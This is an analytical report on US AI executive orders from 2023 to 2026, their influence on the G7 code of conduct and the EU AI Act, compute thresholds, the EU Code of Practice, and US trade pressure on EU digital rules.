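Trump revoked the AI order on his first day back in office, along with 77 other Biden orders and memoranda. A note in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, a copy of part of the US Code, lists it as item (ggg), the 59th entry. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) still describes Biden's AI policies as "overreaching and harmful".

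Revoking Biden's order did not cancel what agencies had already published under it. Its replacement, Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed on 23 January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), directed officials to review every policy, rule and other action that agencies had taken under Biden's order, and to suspend, revise or withdraw those that conflicted with the new aim of American dominance in AI. It also called for an action plan within 180 days, and Trump released the plan in July 2025. The new order placed no safety duties on developers.

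The review had mixed results. Commerce did not finish the reporting rule or the cloud rule. In January 2025, Homeland Security ended the memberships of all its advisory committees. This emptied the AI safety board that Biden's order had created, whose members included several industry leaders.

Other work continued, often under a new name or with a different emphasis. NIST kept its voluntary guidance on generative AI. The AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In April 2025, the White House budget office replaced Biden's rules for the government's own use of AI, but kept agencies' chief AI officers, the public lists of AI systems they use, and a requirement to test high-impact systems before deploying them. A programme that gives researchers access to computing power also continued. In May 2025, Trump ordered officials to revise the screening rules for synthetic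 DNA and make them enforceable.

Carson was therefore partly right. The new administration kept many of the specifications, especially those that helped agencies buy and run AI systems, but dropped the parts that looked like regulation of the companies.

Biden's order used 10²⁶ operations of training compute as a placeholder threshold until the Commerce Department could find a better one, but California and New York later adopted the same figure in their laws on frontier models.

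### The orders of 2026

For the next sixteen months, Trump's AI orders dealt with other matters. The list on the government's website *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* includes orders on childhood cancer research, an AI programme for science called the Genesis Mission, and overriding state laws.

That changed with Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes the order as a sharp turn for an administration that had until then treated oversight mostly as an obstacle. The order revives the idea that the government should see the most powerful models early, but its version is voluntary and much narrower than Biden's.

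Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, had 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who receive it early.

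An earlier draft of the order asked for a 90-day access period, but the final version asks for no more than 30 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), which reports that the industry had complained of overregulation. When Trump called off the planned signing in May, he told reporters that the US was ahead of China and everyone else and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead, according to Newsday. Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026) adds that other tech industry leaders, as well as David Sacks, had reportedly called him too. Trump signed the final version without a ceremony.

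The 30-day period in the White House's order comes before the developer releases a model "to other trusted partners", which may be well before the public gets it. The government could therefore see a model earlier than press reports suggest, since they often describe the period as a review before the model's release. The order does not say how long the partners should have the model before everyone else does.

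| | Order of October 2023 | Order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power over companies | Defense Production Act; emergency powers for the cloud rules | None; the order rules out mandatory licensing |
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological models, until Commerce set other conditions | Those above a classified level of cyber capability |
| Main dangers | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control | Cyberattacks |
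| What developers do | Must report plans, security measures and test results | May give the government access to the model |
| Result | Pilot survey; a proposed rule that never became final | A framework, finished in August 2026 but still unpublished in mid-October |

Trump's order improves on Biden's by letting the government test a model itself instead of reading the company's own account of its tests. Measuring capability directly also avoids a known weakness of compute thresholds, which miss a dangerous model if its developer trained it efficiently. But a company can work out its training compute in advance and outsiders can estimate it, whereas nobody outside the process can check a classified threshold.

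The White House kept more than the threshold secret. According to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), the framework was ready by its 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared.

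A month later, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether companies that join may share their models with foreign governments. Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. This description fits poorly with the text of the order, though a company that sells to the government may find a voluntary request hard to refuse. Without the framework, outsiders cannot tell how much pressure companies face. That month, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed strengthening the order so that trust in AI systems would depend on evidence that others can verify.

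Trump signed another AI order on 29 September, the same day as the accord with industry leaders. It requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their letters, websites and reports. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), the new term covers exactly what US law already defines as AI, and existing rules and contracts are exempt. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress to consider. The order does nothing for safety, and the statutory definition stays the same until Congress votes.

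### How long an executive order lasts

Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of his second term, but earlier orders that it built on have survived changes of president. Its cloud rules built on Obama's 2015 order, which declared a national emergency over cyberattacks, and on an order that Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. Biden kept and extended Trump's order. In June 2025 Trump amended Obama's order but left the emergency in place. Three presidents from two parties have used this series of orders for more than a decade because they all wanted to act against foreign hackers, but there was no such agreement on making American companies report to the government on their AI models.

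Commerce also proposed its reporting rule too late to protect it from a change of administration. If Commerce had issued a final rule, the new administration would have needed a public procedure to withdraw it. But Congress can cancel rules from the last months of an outgoing administration by a simple majority, so the rule had to be final by about August 2024. That was roughly nine months after the order was signed, and Commerce took more than ten months just to publish its proposal. A president who wants a compulsory duty to outlast the administration has to start early in the term or get a statute.

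The order of June 2026 could stay in force until January 2029 if Trump does not change his mind. Its focus on cyberattacks gives it a better chance of surviving a change of party than Biden's order had. But the White House has not published the framework, which is a handicap because states cannot copy it as they could Biden's public threshold.

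## How the US moves of 2023 affected European and international rules

American texts from 2023 clearly influenced European and international rules on AI, but the evidence points mostly to the company commitments of July, not to President Biden's executive order of October. The G7's code of conduct for AI developers reuses whole phrases from the July commitments, and the EU's AI Act repeats much of the same passage. EU negotiators were already discussing stricter rules for the most powerful models when Biden signed the order. The order's training compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations may have been the source of the same figure in an EU draft four weeks later, but negotiators replaced that figure within eight days.

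Similar rules do not prove that one side copied the other, because governments on both sides of the Atlantic spent the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 reacting to it. Shared wording, especially a shared mistake, can support a claim of influence, and dates can rule one out if the supposed source did not yet exist.

### The order of events

| Date | Europe and the G7 | United States |
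|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | The Council of the EU adopts its position, with rules for general-purpose AI systems | |
| 31 May 2023 | Margrethe Vestager announces a joint EU-US code of conduct | |
| 14 June | Parliament adopts its position, with duties for all foundation models | |
| 21 July | | Seven companies accept the White House commitments |
| 7 September | G7 ministers announce a code of conduct | |
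| 2–3 October | The Commission suggests two tiers of rules for foundation models | |
| 6 October | | Bloomberg reports the State Department's criticism of the draft AI Act |
| 24 October | Negotiators discuss a Spanish plan with a tier based on computing power | |
| 30 October | G7 leaders issue the code | Biden signs the executive order |
| 18 November | France, Germany and Italy call for self-regulation | |
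| 28 November | An EU draft sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations | |
| 6 December | A new draft lowers it to 10²⁵ | |
| 8 December | Parliament and the Council agree on the AI Act | |

Parliament and the Council had both written rules for general-purpose AI before the White House announced the company commitments. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note to the member states' ambassadors, explains how their approaches differed. The Council wanted to regulate general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk uses, and to let the Commission adjust the requirements later. Parliament wrote duties for foundation models directly into the law, and these applied before anyone built the model into a product.

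The idea of stricter rules for the strongest models also came before the order. At the 2 and 3 October talks, the Commission suggested good practices for all foundation models and extra obligations, such as outside audits, for some of them (Open Future's *Commission proposes a "two tier compromise solution" for foundation models* (2023)). Spain, which then chaired the Council's meetings, went further in a report for the 24 October talks. It proposed a category of "very capable foundation models" defined by computing power, with red-teaming by approved outside testers, according to the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), an industry statement that opposed the plan. Tech Policy Press reported that by the end of that meeting Parliament had given up its demand for the same rules for every foundation model.

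European papers therefore already included a separate tier for top models, computing power as the measure and red-teaming six days before Biden signed the order. This timing does not fit a European decision to regulate frontier models made only after reading the order. The order may still have had some influence before publication, since European officials may have had some idea of what it would contain. Biden had promised executive action in July, and the two sides met regularly in the TTC.

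### The G7 code of conduct

When Vestager announced the code at Luleå, the plan was to present it to the G7 leaders as a joint transatlantic proposal, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. She called generative AI "a complete game-changer" (The Star's *EU tech chief sees draft voluntary AI code within weeks* (2023)). In July the White House promised to work with allies on an international code in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the document containing the company commitments. The G7 ministers announced their plans for the code in September, according to Digital Policy Alert.

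The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* draws heavily on the July White House commitments. Eight of its eleven recommended actions for developers match the eight commitments. The other three cover risk management policies, international technical standards, and the protection of personal data and intellectual property. The finished code came out on the same day as the executive order, so it cannot have been a response to the published order.

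Both sides claimed credit for the G7 code of conduct. *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, a statement by Inflection AI, one of the companies in the July group, described the code as building on the White House commitments. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that the code reflected EU values (European Commission's *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023)), and the Commission traced its own work on the code back to Luleå. The text supports both accounts, since the list of dangers and the security measures are largely American, while the repeated references to a "risk-based approach" and to "placement on the market", a standard term of EU product law, look European.

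The code has no penalties or threshold, and each country can apply it in its own way. It does say that governments will develop ways to monitor compliance. The OECD opened a public reporting system for companies in February 2025, more than a year after the code appeared.

The code's most lasting effect may be on Recital 110 of the AI Act. Recitals, the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, impose no duties, but courts and regulators use them to interpret the articles. Recital 110 lists the systemic risks that "international approaches" have identified, and its wording shows that the list came from the code.

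| Danger | White House commitments, July 2023 | G7 code, October 2023 | AI Act, recital 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "development, design, acquisition, or use" | "development, design acquisition, or use" | "development, design acquisition, or use" |
| Control of equipment | "control physical systems" | Adds "and interfere with critical infrastructure" | Same as the G7 code |
| Self-copying | "make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'" | Adds "or training other models" | Same as the G7 code |
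| Chain reactions | Not included | Effects on "up to an entire city" | Same as the G7 code |

The G7 drafters dropped the comma between "design" and "acquisition", and the EU's lawmakers kept the mistake, which independent drafting does not explain. The recital also includes "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase from the Bletchley Declaration, which the EU and the US both joined at the British summit on 1 November 2023.

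This is solid evidence that the July commitments influenced an EU law through the G7, but it is harder to judge how much that influence matters. The AI Act's articles require companies to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a list of those risks affects what a regulator will expect. Some of the wording may also have come from the companies rather than the White House. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before the commitments, OpenAI had outside testers check whether the model could copy itself.

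### The dispute over self-regulation

A week after the order, Spain proposed giving the Commission sole power to investigate and enforce certain duties of foundation model providers, including a right to demand access to the model (Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023)). The plan for binding rules then nearly failed.

On 18 November France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against rules for foundation models. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, they argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through a code of conduct based on the G7 principles. Companies would publish technical data sheets on their models, covering intended uses and the results of bias studies. They would face sanctions only after repeated breaches. Three days earlier,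 Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, had said that leaving the issue to later decisions was "not the desired scenario".

Washington had helped write the G7 principles, and three European governments were now using them as an argument against a binding European law. In an open letter, supporters of the law described the G7 code and the US order as non-regulatory efforts and argued that Europe was in a unique position to enforce real rules (Open Markets Institute's *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach*). Both sides cited the American and G7 texts, which therefore influenced the debate without pushing it in a single direction.

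Domestic factors better explain the three governments' position. Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm, attributed it to pressure from their own AI companies. Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on foundation models, noted that France's Mistral AI had complained loudly about the cost of compliance. Germany's Aleph Alpha had signed the European AI Forum's statement in October, before either the order or the G7 code existed.

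The Commission's compromise kept the tiers but weakened the rules, and talks on 27 November still ended without progress (Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*). The draft the Council circulated the next day relied heavily on codes of practice. By 6 December, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) required providers of systemic-risk models to carry out adversarial testing, which was not in the 28 November list of extra duties for these models.

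That duty is the best candidate for a direct effect of the order. On 1 December, Stanford CRFM published a proposed compromise that included internal red-teaming, with results going to the AI Office, and credited this idea to the US order. The negotiators may have read the proposal, but Spain had already proposed red-teaming in October. The negotiators also ignored the Stanford group's main recommendation, which was to define the top tier by a model's impact on society, measured, for instance, by its number of users.

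The final deal of 8 December kept binding duties for all general-purpose models and added stricter ones for models with systemic risk. France, Germany and Italy did not get the self-regulation they wanted, but the deal allowed codes as a way to comply.

### Two thresholds, ten times apart

The 28 November draft presumed that a model had "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations. This was the figure in Biden's executive order, and it is not known to appear in the EU's October papers. The draft also presumed that a model had a significant market impact if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, a measure with no American counterpart. Eight days later the compute threshold was 10²⁵ operations, and it has not changed since.

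The drafts contain no explanation for either number. The order is an obvious possible source for 10²⁶, but researchers were already discussing compute thresholds. RCG, a research group on global catastrophic risks, urged the EU to define frontier models by a compute threshold and referred negotiators to a 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues. American and European officials could have drawn on the same research. The reduction to 10²⁵ is easier to understand, because by the usual estimates it brought GPT-4 within the stricter rules.

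A common formula gives a rough figure for training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

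6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

A training run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations is 3.6 times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the American one. A 400-billion-parameter model crosses the EU threshold after training on about 4.2 trillion tokens and would have crossed the American one after about 42 trillion. The example is realistic, since Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta put its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

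Under the AI Act, the provider of the 400-billion-parameter model must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. It then takes on the Act's extra duties for models with systemic risk. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. Under Biden's order, the company would not have had to report anything about this model, only plans for a successor trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or ownership of a large enough computing cluster.

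No company ever had to comply with both thresholds at once, because Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and the EU's duties for general-purpose models began that August. Models already on the market were given two more years to comply.

Companies objected to any compute threshold. In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (October 2023), Google argued that two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in safety if only one developer has tested its model and cleaned its data. New methods also let smaller models match larger ones. Google wanted performance tests instead, which it compared to crash tests for cars. The European AI Forum likewise saw no link between a given amount of compute and what a model can do.

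Compute is a poor measure of danger, but in 2023 it was the only practical one, and Google conceded that the tests it preferred were not yet established. The AI Act handles this weakness better than the US order did. It presumes that a model above its compute threshold has systemic risk, but the provider can challenge that presumption, and the Commission can also classify a smaller model as having systemic risk. The reason, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 111*, is that systemic risks come from particularly high capabilities.

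### The Code of Practice

The AI Act left much of the detail to a code of practice. In its October paper, Google had proposed a Commission code written with industry. The three governments also wanted a code, and the Commission's November compromise included one. Google and the three governments saw a code largely as an alternative to detailed rules, but the final Act uses it to explain how companies can meet duties that apply anyway. The Act also calls for the drafters to take "international approaches" into account, which gave them a formal basis for considering American and G7 texts.

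Independent experts wrote the Code after consulting companies, researchers and civil society groups, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

- **Transparency** provides a standard form for documenting a model.
- **Copyright** covers a company's policy for respecting European copyright law. Signatories promise, among other things, to respect machine-readable signals from websites that do not want AI companies to use their content.
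- **Safety and Security** applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. They write a safety framework, assess each model against it, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and report the results to the AI Office.

The safety chapter lists four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The White House commitments of July 2023 already covered most of the first three. The Code goes much further on procedure. For example, a signatory must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, while the July commitments set no deadline for reporting any incident.

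The executive order is hard to credit with any of this, since Trump had revoked it almost six months before the Code came out. The Code has more in common with the frameworks that AI companies began to publish in 2023 and that more companies promised to publish at the Seoul summit in 2024.

The Commission announced 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM, as Kroet (2025) reported. In September 2026 its list had 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral AI. It is unclear why the number had fallen. xAI has signed only the safety chapter and must show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are also absent from the list.

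Seven of the sixteen companies that joined the White House commitments have signed the whole Code. This suggests that the largest developers were willing to make similar promises to both governments, but several of the other nine, such as Nvidia and Palantir, are known mainly for other products and had less reason to sign. The Code's signatories now have a task force under the AI Office, which first met in January 2026 (Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model developers see EU launch task force*), whereas the White House commitments never had a similar body.

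### What Washington asked Europe to change

While the White House prepared its own measures, other parts of the US government were asking the EU to regulate less. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the US government sent European governments a paper in 2022 that proposed a narrower definition of AI, a broader exemption for general-purpose AI and more room for individual risk assessments. The paper linked these comments to cooperation in the TTC. In a passage quoted by the law firm Mintz (2023), the US government complained that the definition still covered simple systems, such as "hand-crafted rules-based systems".

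A second critique became public on 6 October 2023, when Bloomberg reported on a State Department analysis of Parliament's version of the Act. The department called some of the rules on large language models "vague or undefined" and warned that compliance costs would hurt smaller European companies while the largest could afford them (TNW's *EU's AI Act will hurt smaller companies, US warns* (2023)). It also predicted less investment in research and said jobs might move elsewhere. Mintz reported that American officials also suggested line-by-line changes to some provisions.

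The State Department also objected that the draft addressed the risks of developing AI models when it should focus on how people use them. Biden's order, signed 24 days later, required developers to report on models still in training. The US government was telling Europe to regulate uses while concluding at home that some models needed attention before anyone used them. These positions do not quite contradict each other, since filing reports is much less burdensome than reducing risks.

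The American criticism had little visible effect on the chapter about general-purpose models. Washington wanted a wider exemption, but the EU created new duties. The definition of AI did move closer to what the US had asked for, and the final Act excludes software that only follows rules written by people. But the Council had already narrowed the definition in its December 2022 position, and several member states wanted this for their own reasons. The French, German and Italian paper comes closest to the State Department's argument about uses, though companies in those countries were making the same argument to their governments.

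### The Brussels effect and the evidence for it

In the rival account, the EU influences the US and other countries. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to set standards outside its borders. Companies may apply EU rules worldwide because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two, and some governments copy EU laws. European officials expected the same effect for AI. The Council's note of November 2023 predicted that the AI Office would become an "international reference point". Meyer (2023) wrote in *Europe's A.I. Act enters the final stretch* that the law's final form would have global significance.

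There is some evidence that governments look to the AI Act. India draws inspiration from it, particularly its risk-based approach and human oversight requirements, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders*, but some civil society groups in South Africa worry about copying European digital rules uncritically. In the US, News From The States found that the Act is a model for many lawmakers interested in consumer protection and a cautionary tale for others. State laws are mixed evidence of its influence, since Colorado borrowed the Act's high-risk category, but California and New York chose Biden's compute threshold even though the EU's was already law.

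The effect on companies is harder to demonstrate. Many signatories of the Code would probably have had a safety framework without it, since Anthropic published its first in September 2023, before the AI Act was final. Changes after August 2025 are a better test. European law would be the most likely cause if signatories began testing or documenting models as the Code requires, including models they released only outside Europe, while Meta, which had not signed, made no such changes. If Meta made the same changes at the same time, competition or shared research would be a better explanation.

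ChatGPT could also have prompted similar rules without any transatlantic influence. China published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, before any of the US moves discussed here, and they took effect that August. China had little reason to follow the US, so ChatGPT alone was evidently enough to make a government act quickly. But it does not explain a missing comma or why an EU draft used exactly 10²⁶. The drafts of the G7 code from September and October 2023 would show who proposed each passage, and the Council's working papers from late November could show whether its officials took the threshold from Biden's order.

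## US trade pressure on EU digital and AI rules since 2025

Since January 2025 the Trump administration has threatened the EU's exports to try to make it loosen its digital rules. Most of the threats concern two laws on online platforms, the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and the Digital Services Act (DSA), while the AI Act is a secondary target. The EU has not repealed any of these laws or exempted American companies from them. It postponed and trimmed parts of the AI Act in 2026, but late technical standards and European worries about competitiveness explain those changes better than American pressure.

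### How a trade threat is meant to change a rule

A trade threat makes a rule costly to people who have nothing to do with it. If Washington taxes European cars because of a digital law, carmakers have a reason to lobby their own governments against that law. The main legal tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. It allows tariffs and other sanctions against countries whose trade practices the US finds "unjustifiable", "unreasonable" or "discriminatory", as Superville and Binkley explained in *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* (2026). A case usually goes through these steps:

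1. Someone complains. A company can file a petition, or the US Trade Representative (USTR), the president's chief trade official, can start a case without one. In July 2026 members of Congress asked Trump for a case on the DMA and the DSA, according to Stanciuc's *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (2026).
2. USTR investigates. It takes advice from a committee of other departments, asks the foreign government for consultations, invites written comments and holds a hearing. In a 2026 case on German drug prices, USTR scheduled the hearing for six weeks after the deadline for comments.
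3. USTR decides whether the practice is unfair and burdens American commerce. If so, it can impose tariffs, or charge fees on foreign services and restrict them.
4. The governments negotiate, with the tariff in force or about to be.
5. The foreign government changes the rule or enforces it less strictly, and the US withdraws the tariff.

US trade pressure works best when the other government gives in before an investigation starts. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its planned tax on digital services, and Canada abandoned the tax. The European Commission has no power to cancel an EU law that way. A full investigation doesn't guarantee a concession either. The US Trade Representative (USTR) opened investigations into digital taxes in 2019 but suspended its retaliation to allow international tax talks. Those talks had produced no results by March 2026, according to ITIF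 (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a tougher line.

Section 301 became more important in February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled that Trump could not use emergency powers for his broadest tariffs. USTR said it would use Section 301 to address many of the same issues, according to Thompson Hine's *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigations* (2026). The new route is slower. USTR opened a case on excess manufacturing capacity in the EU and fifteen other economies on 11 March, but the White House did not propose a tariff until 25 November. Section 301 is still convenient for the US government because it brings the complaint, investigates it and decides the outcome itself.

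### Vance in Paris, February 2025

Vice-President J.D. Vance set out the administration's view at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said "the AI future is not going to be won by handwringing about safety" (quoted by CEPA), but by building things such as power plants and chip factories. He also complained that foreign governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies and said the US would not accept it, though he did not announce a tariff or make a specific demand.

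The Commission adopted its 2025 work programme on the day Vance spoke. The programme listed the proposed AI Liability Directive for withdrawal, and the Commission's stated reason was that it saw no prospect of agreement on the directive. The speech cannot have caused the withdrawal, although it looked like a quick concession to Vance, but the Commission already knew what the new administration thought of European regulation.

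### The letter against the Code of Practice

The US Mission to the EU made the first direct American intervention on the AI Act that spring, when it wrote to the Commission and several European governments to object to the draft Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The mission called the draft "excessively burdensome", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*.

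Reports differ on what the mission wanted. Agence Europe wrote that it insisted on the Code's withdrawal. *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025) reported that it demanded only that the EU not adopt the Code in its current form. The text of Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (2025) supports this milder version, though the headline suggests the stronger one. A Commission spokesman confirmed that the letter had arrived.

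The Commission missed its target date of 2 May and published the Code on 10 July, three weeks before the duties it explains began to apply. The American letter was one possible reason for the delay. Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of 'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice'* also mentions widespread criticism of the draft and an intense lobbying campaign by large technology companies.

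The drafters had also begun to soften the Code before the American letter became public. In March, lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act complained that assessing some risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "now suddenly entirely voluntary" (*Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025)). When Google signed the final version, it said the text came closer to supporting Europe's "innovation and economic goals" than the first version had (Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*). The American letter may have contributed to the softening, but there is no clear sign that it started it.

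The letter did not stop the Code, and American companies did not follow their government's lead. A Commission official said in May that they were still engaging with the drafting, according to Kroet's *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official* (2025). Most of the large American developers later signed the Code.

### The trade deal and the joint statement of August 2025

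European leaders insisted during the tariff talks of mid-2025 that digital law was not negotiable. When a journalist asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen in June whether she might exempt American companies from the DMA, she said that the sovereignty of EU decision-making was "absolutely untouchable" (Agence Europe's *Ursula von der Leyen denies she is prepared to relax application*). Commission Vice-President Teresa Ribera was open to discussing problems with the rules, but said the EU would not tolerate other countries "telling us what laws we should have" (Agence Europe's *Under pressure from US, European Commission continues to deny any relaxation*).

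On 27 July Trump and von der Leyen agreed at Turnberry, in Scotland, on a US tariff of 15% on most European goods. The deal left out steel and aluminium, which faced a 50% tariff. They set out the details in a joint statement on 21 August, in which the two sides committed to "address unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees, which would make companies such as Netflix pay telecoms operators for carrying their traffic. Both sides also promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions.

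The statement does not mention the AI Act, the Code of Practice, the DMA or the DSA. The omission looks deliberate, because the EU made promises about other laws by name, including its rules on deforestation and on companies' sustainability duties. The statement's main reference to AI is that the EU intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips. The statement does not define "unjustified", so Washington can argue that the word covers the DMA, and Brussels can reply that a law with the same rules for every company is justified.

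Trump ended the ambiguity four days later, on 25 August, when he threatened new tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or regulations, which he said were "all designed to harm, or discriminate against, American Technology". He first threatened the EU with a Section 301 case on 5 September, in response to the Commission's $3.5 billion antitrust fine on Google, as Fortnam reported in *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines* (2025).

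In November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told reporters in Brussels that if the EU found a "balanced approach" to its digital rules, the two sides would "handle the steel and aluminium issues" together, Euronews reported. The Commission did not take up the offer. The next month, USTR named European service companies that it said had enjoyed free access to the American market, and warned that US law allowed fees or restrictions on such services. Although the dispute was mostly about platforms, the list included the French AI developer Mistral, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*.

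### Talks about a digital dialogue

By early 2026 both sides doubted that the other would keep to the Turnberry deal. The European Parliament had frozen legislation to cut EU tariffs after Trump threatened new duties in a dispute over Greenland. After the Supreme Court's ruling, the Commission estimated that 7% of EU exports faced tariffs above the agreed 15%, according to Euronews. Parliament then attached conditions to the deal. It later softened these to an expiry date in December 2029 and a suspension if the US has not met its commitments by the end of 2026 (Steptoe's *The EU's Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations*).

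On 1 April the Commission announced that it was in talks with Washington about setting up a dialogue on digital technologies and markets. A spokesperson said the talks could "clear up misunderstandings" but that EU legislation was "non-negotiable", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission and Washington to launch dialogue to strengthen cooperation*. The trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, told Corlin in an interview, *We are ready to discuss digital rules with the US*, that "we cannot give anything that concerns our legislation, but we are ready to talk." He suggested child safety online and fair competition as common subjects, and said that the Americans had little interest in reviving the TTC and did not seem to want a "formal structure".

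US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer described the talks more ambitiously, saying in April that his government was discussing the DMA with the Commission "really for the first time ever" (quoted in Broadbent, Balbontin and colleagues, 2026, *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies*). He told a House committee that he hoped for "outcomes" from the EU, South Korea and Australia on digital regulation (The Korea Times, 2026).

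Both positions could be sincere, because the Commission can change how it enforces a law without changing the law. Table.Media's *Digital Regulation* (2026) reported that the US government was to be involved in implementing the EU's rules, though the rules were not negotiable. This worried the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies. In *EU-US tech talks*, the Alliance accepted that the Commission has discretion in enforcement but argued that outside political pressure should not influence how the Commission uses it.

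### The Google fine of July 2026

On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA for favouring its own services in its search engine and app store. Greer replied the same day that "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire" (USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026)). On 24 July Trump wrote that the US would "immediately initiate a 301 Investigation". He predicted a "substantial" tariff and said the penalties would be "entirely" reversed, according to Hallam's *Trump threatens EU with tariff probe over Google, tech fines* (2026).

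The fine had little to do with AI, but Greer also attacked two other DMA measures that do concern it, on Android and Google Search, calling them "a de facto forced technology transfer". When the Commission opened the two proceedings in January, it wanted to give rival AI assistants the same access to Android features as Google's Gemini, and to examine whether chatbot makers could obtain Google's search data. A dispute over the DMA can therefore affect who is able to compete in AI, even if nobody mentions the AI Act.

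It is unclear whether USTR has formally opened the case that Trump promised. USTR's *Section 301 Investigations* listed no case on EU digital rules in spring 2026, and in November Echikson and Bologa wrote only that Trump had spoken about launching one. The 15% tariff that the White House proposed for EU goods on 25 November came from the separate case on excess manufacturing capacity (NewsIreland.EU, *US threatens EU with new tariffs*, 2026). The US does not need a digital case to have leverage, since it could offer to lower that tariff in return for changes to digital rules.

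### The American and European arguments

US officials argue that EU digital rules single out American companies. Trump said that foreign digital rules "give a complete pass to China's largest Tech Companies", and Greer said the EU "continues to target the most competitive U.S. companies". Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, criticized "the AI Act's stifling effect on AI development in Europe" and warned that Europe could miss an economic revolution. The administration also regularly describes the DSA as censorship, and Vance said in Paris that American AI would not become "a tool for authoritarian censorship".

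The EU replies that its rules apply to every company that does business in Europe, and that only Europeans can set them. European officials have repeated the second point more often, perhaps because they can make it without arguing about what the laws do.

The claim that the AI Act discriminates against American companies is weak if it means that the law treats them differently. The Act does not mention nationality, and providers of Chinese or French models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations have the same duties as providers of American ones. But most models above that threshold are American, so the heaviest duties fall mainly on American companies. USTR would not need to prove discrimination to act under Section 301, which also covers "unreasonable" practices, including some that break no trade agreement.

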